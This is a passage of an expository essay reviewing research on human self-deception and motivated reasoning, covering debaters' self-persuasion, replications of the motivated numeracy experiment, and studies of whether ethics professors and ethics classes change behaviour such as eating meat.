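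Some participants could choose ten questions and find out whether they had answered them correctly. Online, people who were about to write essays had got about 80% of their chosen questions right, compared with 67% for people who were about to estimate their scores. This gap is not good evidence that the essay writers were looking for good news, because their choices gave an almost perfectly fair picture of their results, while the other group picked unusually hard questions, perhaps to check doubtful answers. When the experiment was repeated in a laboratory with 100 students, the essay writers did choose questions that flattered them, by about 12 points.

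Soldà and colleagues also predicted that the freedom to choose would widen the gap in confidence between the two groups, but they found no clear evidence for this. They estimated that confidence made the essays more persuasive. Among the online and laboratory participants who could choose their questions, each extra question that a writer believed she had got right raised the reviewers' guess by about 0.6. The estimate assumes that doing the essay first affected its persuasiveness only by changing the writer's confidence, which they acknowledge is restrictive. The order could also matter in another way, because a writer who has just learned that she got eight out of ten right can tell her readers so.

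### Students rated by their classmates

Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, looked for the same link outside the laboratory. They studied 73 first-year students at two London universities. Nearly all of the students had first met the others in their tutorial groups within the previous three weeks. After the first tutorial, the students privately predicted the grade and rank that they and each classmate would get for the next assignment, and earned £1 for each exactly correct prediction.

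Students who rated themselves higher than their results justified also got higher ratings from their classmates. After allowing for actual performance, the correlation between self-ratings and classmates' ratings was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for ranks, where 1 would be a perfect match. Six weeks later the correlations were 0.40 and 0.47, so the classmates had not learned to correct for the students' overconfidence.

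A correlation of this kind can arise without anyone deceiving themselves or others. If a student speaks fluently in a tutorial, she and her classmates may all expect her to get a good mark. If she then writes an ordinary essay, they will all have made the same honest mistake. Lamba and Nityananda checked that sex, age and family income did not explain the result, but they did not change anyone's confidence, as the Munich experiment did using coloured balls.

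The same difficulty affects a study of almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys that Scientific American describes. Over two years, boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular, but their overconfidence did not improve their sporting performance or mental health. Boys who overrated their intelligence did not become more popular. Measuring the boys repeatedly makes it less likely that popularity came first, but another quality, such as boldness, could have caused both the overconfidence and the popularity.

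### Debaters who argue for a side at random

Competitive debating offers a better test outside the laboratory, because debaters argue for whichever side they draw. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. In each round, organisers announced a motion, such as one regretting the EU's introduction of freedom of movement. Debaters had 15 minutes to prepare without looking anything up, and answered questions just before the debate and again afterwards.

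The researchers measured three things, including debaters' belief in factual statements that would help one side, such as a claim about how many British people thought the Schengen Area did more harm than good. They also measured confidence in the case for the motion by asking debaters to estimate the probability that the side supporting the motion would win most of the other debates taking place at the same time. They asked about other debates so that debaters' opinions of their own skill would not affect the estimate. Both questions carried cash prizes for accuracy.

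To measure attitudes, the researchers had debaters divide up to €10 of research money between a neutral charity and one whose work fitted one side of the motion. In the freedom of movement debate, the second charity was a group that campaigns for freedom of movement. Debaters chose among nine ordered splits, and the more extreme ones gave less money in total. The researchers carried out one of the choices, so the answers affected real donations. They scored each choice by how many steps it lay towards the motion's side.

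The table shows how much answers differed between debaters assigned to support the motion and those assigned to oppose it. For comparison, it also shows the difference between debaters whose own politics matched the motion and other debaters.

| | Assigned side, before debate | Assigned side, after debate | Own politics, before debate | Own politics, after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual beliefs (0–100) | 7.2 | 5.1 | 4.6 | 1.4* |
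| Confidence in the motion's case (0–100) | 5.9 | 7.9 | −1.4* | −0.7* |
| Donation (steps) | 0.10* | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08* |

*Not statistically significant.

Preparing a randomly assigned case for fifteen minutes changed debaters' factual beliefs more than their politics did. Hearing the other side for an hour did not clearly reduce the effect, although debaters could list more opposing arguments afterwards. Most of the shift in factual beliefs remained the next day. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 also made no clear difference. More experienced debaters changed their factual beliefs by about 4 points, compared with 10 for less experienced debaters, but experience did not reduce the effect on confidence.

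These shifts are modest. Relative to the spread of people's answers, the average effect across the three measures was about a fifth of that in earlier laboratory experiments. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier effects may be larger because journals favour striking results and laboratory researchers choose topics on which opinions are easy to shift.

Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the data in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)* and confirmed the main findings. When they controlled for debaters' beliefs at the start of the competition, the shift in factual beliefs fell only from 7.2 to 6.2 points, and the shift in donations remained insignificant. But they found that debaters who argued for a motion had moved 9.3 points towards it since the start, while those who argued against it had not moved away from it and, if anything,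 had moved 1.5 points towards it.

Schwardmann and colleagues had concluded that both sides persuaded themselves equally, because the judges' beliefs fell about midway between theirs. Both findings could be correct. If something unrelated to the debaters' roles, such as the choice of questions, moved everyone's answers about 5.4 points towards the motion, then each side's role moved its answers 3.9 points towards the position it argued.

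### Why beliefs moved more than donations

The weak result for donations could be a measurement problem. The charity question was the last and most complicated, and debaters had only a few minutes before they had to speak. The assigned side had no effect on donations in the online competitions, where supervision was looser, but it had a small, barely significant effect in the in-person ones. *Self-Persuasion* (2019), an earlier version of the study that covered only two competitions, reported a shift. The effect was also significant after the debates, when debaters were less rushed, though the increase from before to after was not statistically significant.

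Bad measurement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because answers to the same question differed clearly with the debaters' politics, by 0.38 steps. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of the assigned side extends up to about 0.29 steps. Relative to the usual spread of answers, even that upper limit is only about half the shift in factual beliefs. Debaters apparently changed their view of the facts more readily than their view of which causes deserved money.

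The service hypothesis would predict this. A debater wants to win, and believing convenient facts may help her argue, but giving money to a different charity would not. Her reasoning adjusted her beliefs to suit a goal she already had. However, nobody had asked the debaters to reflect on their values, and 15 minutes spent preparing a speech is a poor test of whether reflection could change those values.

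Donations are also an imperfect measure of final goals. Someone who cares only about people's welfare might give less to a campaign for free movement after deciding that free movement does harm, even though her final goal hasn't changed. The same problem affects the table's most encouraging result for the revision hypothesis. Donations followed the debaters' politics before the debates but hardly did afterwards. An hour of argument seems to have weakened the effect of political loyalty on donations, but it may have done so by changing the debaters' beliefs about what would help.

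### Which parts of Trivers's theory have support

The best-supported part of the theory is that people form more convenient beliefs when they have someone to persuade. This happened in Munich, in the essay experiments and at the debating competitions. The evidence that such beliefs then help persuade others is weaker. It comes mainly from the experiment with coloured balls, the only one that randomly changed people's private confidence without giving them anything new to tell the listener. At the debating competitions, judges gave slightly higher scores to speakers whose beliefs happened to match their side, but the link was only marginally significant.

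Trivers's explanation of why belief persuades has hardly any direct support. He thought that people who believe what they say avoid the nervousness that gives liars away. The lie-detection sessions could not test this, and readers of an online essay cannot see whether the writer is nervous. None of these experimenters checked whether people still had the truth stored somewhere in their minds. Schwardmann and van der Weele call self-deception a useful metaphor and do not claim that their contestants held two contradictory beliefs.

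The debaters' beliefs may also have resulted from their efforts to persuade. In Mercier and Sperber's theory, people who have to argue for something think mostly of reasons in its favour, and may then find those reasons convincing. The debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and this imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift in factual beliefs and 44% of the shift in confidence. Schwardmann and colleagues could not tell whether self-persuasion was a strategy or a by-product of preparing a case. The by-product explanation fits the Munich contestants less well, because they would say only one sentence and had no case to prepare, although they may have begun rehearsing reasons to think well of themselves.

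Mercier, who was not involved in the experiments, told Scientific American that overconfidence may backfire in the long run. The London students' overconfidence still impressed their classmates after six weeks, but that left little chance to see how it might affect a friendship or a career. The employers in Munich met each contestant once and could not punish anyone who had misled them.

None of these studies directly tests whether self-deception evolved because it helped people deceive others. That would require evidence that the tendency is partly inherited and that it helped our ancestors leave more descendants. People could instead learn from experience that confidence impresses others. The contestants who expected confidence to help them, and who inflated their estimates more, could have learned to expect this at school.

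## Studies of whether better reasoners are more biased

Experience reduced the shift in debaters' factual beliefs but not the shift in their confidence, so it is unclear whether skill at reasoning protects people from convenient beliefs or helps them justify those beliefs. Psychologists have mostly studied this with political questions, because they can guess fairly well from a person's party which answer she would like to be true.

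Greater ability could strengthen people's bias, weaken it or leave it unchanged, regardless of its effect on their accuracy. Suppose one voter answers 60% of factual questions correctly when the truth suits her party and 40% when it does not. A more able voter might score 75% and 55%. She knows more unwelcome facts but is equally biased, because the gap is still 20 points. If she scored 85% and 50%, she would be more accurate than the first voter on both kinds of question but also more biased, because the gap would be 35 points.

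### The motivated numeracy experiment

The best-known evidence that ability strengthens the bias comes from *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, which Kahan, Dawson and colleagues circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. They gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning skill at drawing correct conclusions from numbers. They then showed each person the results of an invented study. For some people, the study was about a cream for skin rashes, and the results were the first two columns of numbers below.

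| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share who got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

People who used the cream were less likely to recover: 223 out of 298 got better, compared with 107 out of 128 who did not use it. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that two common shortcuts would make the cream look effective. One is to notice that most people who used the cream got better. The other is to notice that more than twice as many people got better with it as without it, which ignores that far more people had used it. For half the participants, they swapped the column headings so that the same numbers favoured the cream.

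Other participants saw these numbers presented as results from a study of cities, some of which had banned people from carrying concealed handguns. The columns showed the number of cities where crime fell and the number where it rose. Kahan and colleagues assumed that liberal Democrats would prefer to find that a ban reduced crime, and that conservative Republicans would prefer to find that it increased crime.

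Across all versions, 59% of people chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. On the skin cream problem, more numerate people did better and politics made no real difference. About 75% of the most numerate tenth answered it correctly, compared with 57% of the most numerate tenth on the gun control problem. Kahan and colleagues estimated with a statistical model how much more often partisans read the gun control table correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. The estimated gap was 25 percentage points for people who got three numeracy questions right and 45 points for those who got seven right.

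Numeracy helped people reach the correct answer mainly when that answer was welcome to them. Highly numerate liberal Democrats were 32 percentage points more likely than less numerate ones to see that a ban had reduced crime, but only 11 points more likely to see that it had increased crime. Among conservative Republicans, the highly numerate were 21 points more likely to reach the correct answer when it was welcome and 3 points more likely when it was not. Neither the 11-point nor the 3-point difference was reliably different from zero.

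Kahan and colleagues explain this result by suggesting that people stop thinking once they reach an answer they like. A quick look at the table suggests the wrong answer. A numerate person accepts that answer if she likes it. If she doesn't, she looks harder, does the calculation and finds that the data support her side. A less numerate person may look just as hard without finding the mistake.

*Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) objects that this mechanism involves motivation to reason but not motivated reasoning. Whether that is right depends partly on how motivated reasoning is defined. In Kunda's account, motives work by affecting which strategies people use, and deciding when to stop checking could count as a strategy. But the objection makes the result less alarming, because numerate people who did the sum used their skill to reach a correct answer, and the experiment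 doesn't show them using it to construct a false one.

The estimate was also imprecise. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points. If about a tenth of the participants scored seven or more on the numeracy test, only 50 or 60 of those high scorers saw a gun control table.

### Attempts to repeat the experiment

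Ballarini and Sloman published the first failure to reproduce the result in 2017, but their study had only 55 participants, nearly all of them liberal. A guest post on Kahan's blog, Cultural Cognition's *Key Insight* (2017), questioned whether Ballarini and Sloman's study, which tested a way to reduce bias, was a convincing replication. Kahan and Ellen Peters then repeated the experiment with 1,596 people and reported the same effect. They argued that a fair test needs a large sample representative of ordinary Americans, and that small groups of easily recruited volunteers might miss the effect.

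Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, showed the same numbers to 746 people, most of them British. In their political version, the table was about whether a strict immigration policy increased or decreased radicalization. People's readings of the table again depended on their politics, and more numerate people were more accurate, but the political bias did not grow with numeracy. Connor and colleagues had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money, so they could have missed a modest effect. Unlike the original participants, everyone had also spent ten minutes researching the topic first.

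In 2021, Emil Persson and colleagues ran a much larger, preregistered test with 3,000 participants. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports that Persson's team found no general tendency for numeracy to increase the effect of political ideology. Yu and Opfer ran their own study of 1,000 Americans, recruited through an online marketplace for small jobs, and also did not find the effect when they classified participants by their politics.

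Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, designed their study to meet Kahan's objection about samples. They used a panel drawn at random from the US population, which one of the original authors confirmed was representative enough. The 2,355 participants each saw a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation. They were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read it correctly when the answer suited their politics. Numerate people were more accurate whether or not the answer was welcome, and their bias was almost exactly the same size as other people's.

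| Study | Participants | Political topic | Did bias grow with numeracy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 | Gun control | Yes |
| Kahan and Peters | 1,596 | Gun control | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746 | Immigration | No |
| Persson and colleagues | 3,000 | Gun control | Not consistently |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 | Five topics | No |
| Yu and Opfer | 1,000 | Gun control | No, when classified by politics |

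Only about 470 of Stagnaro and colleagues' participants saw the gun control table, slightly fewer than in the original experiment, so their test of that topic alone was not especially powerful. But the result leaned in the opposite direction from the original. Less numerate people were 19 percentage points more accurate when the gun control result suited them, while more numerate people were only 2 points more accurate. Of the five topics, only taxation showed a pattern like the original, and it was not statistically significant.

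Researchers disagree about how many other studies support Kahan's finding. Connor and colleagues counted four successes among five earlier attempts, including Kahan and Peters's own. Stagnaro and colleagues credited one independent team, in Australia, with replicating the finding, and listed six failures and three mixed results. Their list includes later studies, and the counts may also differ because some experiments found that partisans misread unwelcome tables without clearly showing that numerate partisans did so more often.

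### Loyalty and prior beliefs

Besides having different loyalties, Democrats and Republicans have often read different newspapers and heard about different studies, so they start with different beliefs about gun control. When Kahan and colleagues swapped the column headings, they changed both whether the result suited a person's party and whether it fitted what that person already believed. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased?*, argue that experiments of this type cannot separate the effects of these two changes. Psychologists in the 1970s made much the same criticism of early research on motivated reasoning.

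People only had to say what the table showed, but someone who is unsure of her arithmetic can reasonably use her prior beliefs to check it. Suppose she thinks a study of a handgun ban has an 80% chance of finding less crime. Her sum gives the opposite answer, and she knows she gets such sums right 80% of the time. Her belief and her sum are equally strong evidence, so she should think each answer equally likely. She might then reject a correct sum without any wish to please her party.

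This would explain why numerate people are more biased only if they also held stronger beliefs or relied on them more, because they have better reason to trust their sums. Yu and Opfer found some evidence for this when they classified people by what each person had expected the study to show, instead of by party. The more numerate people were, the more their accuracy depended on whether the table matched their expectations. This was also true for the skin cream, on which neither party has a position.

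However, Yu and Opfer had not planned this analysis, and, oddly, numerate people in their study did worse than others on two of the four versions of the problem. Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs. People were 6 points more accurate when the table matched their prior beliefs, but numeracy did not change this. Adjusting for these beliefs reduced the political bias only from 9.3 to 8.1 points, so beliefs about the particular policy do not explain most of it.

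Tappin and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by calculating how far each person should change her mind. They showed about 500 Americans 16 political statements, such as a claim that average wages had risen during Barack Obama's last four years as president. People gave the probability that each statement was true, and then saw the word "true" or "false", which they knew would be correct two-thirds of the time. Later they gave a new probability. If a person's first answer was *p* and she saw "true", Bayes' rule for combining beliefs with evidence says that her new answer should be

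(*p* × 2/3) / (*p* × 2/3 + (1 − *p*) × 1/3).

Someone who began at 60% should move to 75%. Moving to 80% would be too far, and moving to 65% would not be far enough. The calculation starts from each person's initial belief, so a Democrat and a Republican can begin far apart without either counting as biased.

Participants also took a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which uses problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to find the price of the ball. Many people think of 10 cents before they work out that the answer is 5 cents. Participants who did well on the test came closer to the probabilities Bayes' rule required.

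The results on political bias were less clear. In both of Tappin and colleagues' studies, the higher people scored on the test, the more they responded to welcome messages relative to unwelcome ones, as Kahan's theory predicts. Tappin and colleagues point out that in the first study, low scorers had the opposite bias and believed unwelcome messages too readily, while high scorers were about right. That explanation fits the first study well, but in the second, low scorers responded too little to both kinds of message, and high scorers did better mainly with the welcome ones. These experiments are therefore better evidence that reflection improves accuracy than that it never increases bias.

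Tappin and colleagues also argue that researchers should measure beliefs instead of asking people what they think of the evidence, because people's opinion of evidence may not match its effect on their beliefs. They cite a 1987 study by Kunda, who showed people research linking coffee to a disease in women. Women who drank a lot of coffee criticised the research more than other people did, yet they substantially raised their estimates of their own risk. The meat eater might similarly criticise the argument about pigs and still become less sure that eating them is acceptable.

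### Intelligence, education and the news

Two studies from 2026 use factual claims and news instead of tables. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) asked 504 people in Britain to rate news messages, collecting 4,963 ratings. People favoured messages that suited their views. They tested whether this bias was related to cognitive reflection or to inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a ready response. Any relation was probably small. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to be associated with less bias than with more, while the results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

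In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated* (2026), Cefala, Kartal and colleagues gave a 16-question news quiz to 3,682 people in Austria, Germany and Britain, and paid them for correct answers. Most questions concerned immigration, climate change, inequality, or science and public health. A separate survey recorded people's opinions on each topic. The researchers measured ability with a short test of completing visual patterns, and used education as a second measure.

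When the truth conflicted with their opinions, people answered only about 40% of two-choice questions correctly, which is worse than guessing. They did 18 percentage points better when the truth suited them. People with higher ability, measured by how many patterns they could complete, were more accurate in both cases. Accuracy was about 1 point higher for each extra pattern, so the gap stayed almost the same. Education may have narrowed the gap slightly, but this result was only marginally significant.

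The overall result hid differences between topics. The table shows how much the bias rose, in percentage points, with each extra point on the pattern test or each extra level of education.

| Topic | Pattern test (0–12) | Education (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Science and public health | +0.7 | +4.1* |
| Climate change | +0.7 | −0.9 |
| Immigration | +0.4 | −4.5* |
| Inequality | −1.4* | −0.3 |

*Statistically significant at the 5% level.

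Between the lowest and highest levels of education, the bias grew by about 16 points on science and shrank by about 18 points on immigration. With eight estimates, luck would produce at least one significant result about a third of the time, so three are unlikely to be luck alone. But each person answered only four science questions, and education was not randomly assigned. The effect on science was also significant only for education, not for the pattern test.

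Cefala and colleagues explain the differences with a model in which people decide how much effort to make. A correct answer is worth 1 to a person if it suits her opinion and 1 − *v* if it doesn't, so *v* measures how much she dislikes unwelcome truths. If her ability is *θ*, her effort increases with *θ*(2 − *v*)/2. When *v* is a half, she needs a third more ability to make as much effort as someone with no preference, assuming that she finds it worth trying at all. Ability should therefore reduce bias if more able people have no stronger preferences about a topic than anyone else. If their preferences are stronger, this can cancel or outweigh the benefit of ability. More able people in the study tended to have stronger opinions about science.

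Participants then retook the quiz with a hint for each question, knowing that each hint had a 75% chance of being right. They changed only 31% of the answers that a hint contradicted, and were slightly less willing to give up an answer that suited their opinions. On science, this reluctance seemed greater among people who did well on the pattern test, though the evidence was weaker than for education.

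Bias also seems to depend on how hard the questions are. Cefala and colleagues contrast their 18-point gap with one of about 2 points in an easier quiz from another study. In Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson's *Motivated Numeracy* (2023), people became much less biased after seeing a simpler version of a numerical problem. This fits Kunda's view that people need a reasonable case for the conclusion they want, which is hard to make when the right answer is obvious. But abler people were not less biased overall, even though they find the same questions easier. Yu and Opfer also found that showing the numbers as lines raised accuracy from 43% to 56%, but helped no more with questions about gun control than with those about skin cream.

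### Bias in oneself and in others

In *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot* (2012), Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether people with greater cognitive ability are better at noticing their own bias. The bias blind spot is the tendency to think that other people are more biased than oneself. They described several well-known errors of judgement to participants and asked how likely they and other people were to make each one. Most participants thought others were more likely to make the errors, and those with greater cognitive ability showed this tendency just as strongly, if anything slightly more so.

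More able people do somewhat better on some of these problems, so a few may have been right to think themselves less prone to error. But West and colleagues found that people without a blind spot were no better at avoiding the errors. Knowing that one might be biased does not seem to give much protection. Babcock and colleagues found the same when they warned students about bias.

Stanovich and West have also studied myside bias, the tendency to find, judge and test evidence in ways that favour one's own opinions. In one experiment, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to let Germany ban an equally dangerous American car. Students with higher scores on university entrance tests were about as biased as the rest. Stanovich, West and Maggie Toplak reviewed such studies in 2013 and concluded that myside bias has very little to do with intelligence,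 although intelligent people make many other errors less often.

Myside bias need not come from self-interest, and trusting evidence that fits what one already knows may sometimes be reasonable. But these experiments mostly avoid the difficulties of the numeracy table, because people do not have to do a hard calculation. Like the larger replications of Kahan's experiment and the overall result from Cefala and colleagues, they suggest that better reasoners are usually about as biased as other people. Education may strengthen the bias on science, and reflection may weaken it a little on politics, but neither effect is well enough established to support a general rule.

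Schwitzgebel and Ellis were therefore probably right that academic intelligence does not protect people from rationalization, at least in politics. Their suggestion that intelligence may make rationalization worse has less support. Their claim about philosophical training needs different evidence, since none of these studies compared philosophers with other people.

### What party loyalty can show about evolved drives

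Kahan and colleagues argue that biased political beliefs can be useful to the person who holds them. An ordinary citizen's mistake about gun control has almost no effect on crime or the law, but if she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust and perhaps even work. On this view, a clever person who protects her standing in her group is using her intelligence well from her own point of view, although everyone suffers if all voters do the same.

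None of these studies measured the desire to belong or to keep the respect of one's group, which could well be an evolved drive. Participants reported their party or their opinions, but someone may support a party because of her upbringing, her income or an argument that persuaded her. They also answered online, where their friends could not see them, so a wish to impress others could have affected their answers only through habit or through how they wanted to see themselves. In Cefala and colleagues' quiz, participants also lost money when they gave convenient answers that were wrong.

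A more direct test of the service hypothesis would offer people something most of them clearly want, such as money or status, and measure whether better reasoners bias their beliefs more to get it. The political studies are weaker evidence, but they count against the idea that better reasoners are simply better advocates for what they already want. Better reasoners learn more of the facts their side would rather deny, and they show the same bias as everyone else. How they use those facts depends on what they want, which numeracy tests and news quizzes don't measure.

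## Studies of whether moral reflection changes conduct

Numeracy tests can measure whether people read a table correctly, but not whether they would change their behavior for a good reason. To study that, researchers have examined professional ethicists. They have also given moral arguments to students and volunteers and recorded what the participants then decided, bought or gave away.

### What ethics professors say and what they do

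If moral reflection improves conduct, ethics professors should behave at least a little better than their colleagues, since they presumably do more of it. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have tested this in several ways. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), they surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors from other departments. Their 2011 draft, *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, gives detailed figures on eating the meat of mammals.

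| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating it was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Meals with it per week | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Ate none at all | 27% | 20% | 13% |

These are the professors' own reports, and some understated how often they ate such meat. Of those who said they ate it once a week, 21% had eaten it at their last evening meal, when the figure should have been 14% at most. A question about one particular meal is harder to answer misleadingly, and the three groups' answers to it differed only marginally.

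Simple arithmetic explains much of the contrast between the ethicists' opinions about eating meat and what they ate. Among professors outside philosophy, 23% of those who thought eating meat was bad had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 51% of the rest. Ethicists were 41 points more likely to hold this opinion. If the opinion caused the whole 28-point difference, we would expect their rate of meat-eating to be about 11 points lower (0.41 × 28), and it was 8 points lower. Ethicists therefore seem to act on this opinion about as often as other professors do, though more than a quarter of the ethicists who held it had eaten meat at their last evening meal.

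Only 9% of ethicists thought that a typical professor had no duty to give to charity, compared with about a quarter of the other professors. Yet ethicists who gave reported donating 3.7% of their income, almost the same as professors outside philosophy. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the people they contacted that they would donate $10 to charity for a completed survey. Ethicists' response rate was 59% with or without the promise, while that of other philosophers rose from 59% to 67%. When the researchers sent emails that appeared to come from students, all three groups replied at about the same rate.

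Schwitzgebel and Rust, in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, conclude that ethicists on average behave indistinguishably from other professors. A replication with 417 professors in German-speaking countries had mostly the same result, except that ethicists there held stricter views on eating meat and reported eating less of it. Even so, American and European professors differed from each other much more than ethicists differed from their colleagues.

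Reflection might have no effect on conduct, or it might improve some people's conduct while giving others excuses. People drawn to ethics might also behave worse than average without it. Another explanation, suggested by Schwitzgebel, is that people mostly aim to be about as good as those around them. An ethicist who decides that everyone should eat less meat may still eat as much of it as her colleagues do. Surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations because the professors were not randomly assigned to ethics.

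### Philosophers and the order of cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that the order in which people read pairs of imaginary cases affected philosophers' moral judgments as much as other people's, though philosophers might be expected to hold steadier opinions. In one pair, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the Push case, you can stop it only by pushing a man into its path. Most people think it wrong to push the man, and many think it acceptable to flip the switch, but people who read Push first are more likely to condemn flipping the switch as well.

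At the end, the researchers asked about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming them as a side effect of achieving it. This would justify treating the two cases differently. In *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, Schwitzgebel (2012) reports that 62% of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read Switch first, but only 46% if they had read Push first. When the researchers also varied the order of a second pair of cases, the figures were 70% and 28%. Ethics specialists with doctorates shifted almost as much, from 62% to 29%. Schwitzgebel concludes that many of them had chosen a principle to fit judgements they had already made for other reasons.

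That conclusion now looks less secure. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, repeated the experiment with 497 philosophers and 921 other academics. The order of the cases again affected how people judged them, but it did not clearly change philosophers' support for double effect, which was 59% with Switch first and 62% with the other case first. This does not refute the 2012 result, because the new experiment differed in several ways and only 66 philosophers who did not know the earlier research took a version close to the original. But the evidence that order affects philosophers' judgements of cases is now stronger than the evidence that it affects the principles they endorse.

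The 2015 experiment also tested whether reflection helps. Half of the participants had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering and were told to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. They took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. The effect was just as large among philosophers who said they were experts on these cases or had held a stable opinion beforehand. Wording also affected philosophers' choices in problems about a disease or a nuclear accident, where 79% preferred a gamble when the options described how many people would die, and 32% when they described how many would be saved.

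Reflection did change some judgements. Among people who had to wait, 39% rated the two boxcar cases as morally equal, compared with 54% of the others. But reflection didn't stop people from being influenced by the order in which they saw the cases. This influence wouldn't serve any evolved drive, and it probably comes partly from a wish to be consistent with one's last answer. The same wish could help a moral argument succeed, because someone who condemns cruelty to dogs may feel she must also condemn cruelty to pigs.

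### Time to think and something to think about

People in the 2015 experiment had extra time but no new argument. In 2012 the psychologists Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene varied both the time people had and the argument they read. They used Haidt's story about Julie and Mark, the brother and sister who sleep together, followed by either a weak or a strong argument in the couple's defence. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved because children of close relatives are often unhealthy, so disgust is a poor guide when the couple used contraception. People who answered immediately responded about equally to both arguments. Among those who first had two minutes to think, people who had read the strong argument were more accepting of the couple than people who had read the weak one.

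This result is striking because the strong argument was that people should discount a feeling because it had evolved for a purpose that did not apply. In Haidt's social intuitionist model, private reflection rarely has such an effect. But the participants were judging two fictional strangers, and their answers required no sacrifice. They probably found incest just as disgusting as before. The result also needs to be repeated, since larger replications published in 2022 failed to reproduce another experiment from the same paper, in which solving tricky problems first seemed to change people's moral judgements.

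In 2018, Matthew Stanley and colleagues found much less change in people's choices. They asked people to choose between two options in a moral dilemma, showed them reasons for one or both options, and asked them to choose again. People were slightly more likely to change their choice after reading reasons against it than after reading reasons for it, but most kept it whatever they read. They also rated the reasons on their own side as better. The design may have encouraged this, since people committed to an answer just before they saw the reasons.

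### Classes on the ethics of eating meat

The best evidence that moral arguments can change what people do comes from university classes. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) describes an experiment on whether studying the ethics of eating meat leads students to buy less of it. Singer, whose book *Animal Liberation* persuaded many people to stop eating meat, and Cokelet expected that it would. Schwitzgebel, who had found no such effects in years of studying ethics professors, expected no detectable change.

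The experiment took place in four large philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside. For one week, some of the 1,143 students studied the ethics of eating meat and the others studied the ethics of giving to charity. The meat group read a ten-page article by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that the pleasure of eating meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. They discussed it for 50 minutes and could watch a short film. About a week later, 43% of them agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 students, who did not know that anyone would examine their purchases.

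All the teaching assistants who led the meat discussions were vegetarians, and some told their students so. For *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer ran a second experiment in which most of the assistants were not vegetarians and only half of the classes saw the film. The table gives the share of purchases containing meat in both experiments. It leaves out purchases under $4.99, which were mostly drinks and snacks.

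| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | |
| Studied meat | 51.6% | 45.3% |
| Studied charity | 51.6% | 51.9% |
| **Second experiment** | | |
| Studied meat, with film | 51.4% | 36.7% |
| Studied meat, without film | 50.0% | 46.8% |
| Not in the courses | 52.0% | 53.0% |

The drop among students who did not see the film was not significant, though it became barely significant when the researchers included smaller purchases. Students cut back by about the same amount whether or not their teaching assistant was a vegetarian.

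Both experiments have weaknesses. The researchers could not assign students to classes entirely at random, and in the second experiment they had receipts for only 113 of the students who studied meat. In the first, they also gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant, and about 10% of voucher users in each group chose a meal without meat. This result does not support the receipt data, but it does not contradict it either, because only 373 students used a voucher, too few to rule out a difference of about 6 percentage points.

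The students gave up fairly little. In the first experiment, their larger meat purchases fell by about one eighth. Going without meat did not cost them extra, since a grilled cheese sandwich was cheaper than most meat dishes, and some students may have bought more snacks instead. They did give up some meals they would presumably have enjoyed.

The change lasted at least several weeks with no sign of fading. The researchers had hoped to follow students for a year or more, but the pandemic prevented it. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe a longer study by Jalil, Tasoff and Bustamante, in which economics students heard a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58% to 54%, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. A later analysis of more than 100,000 meals over three years found a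 reduction of 5.6 percentage points with no sign of reversal. These findings are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how long such effects last. Because the talk covered health, some students may also have eaten less meat to protect their hearts.

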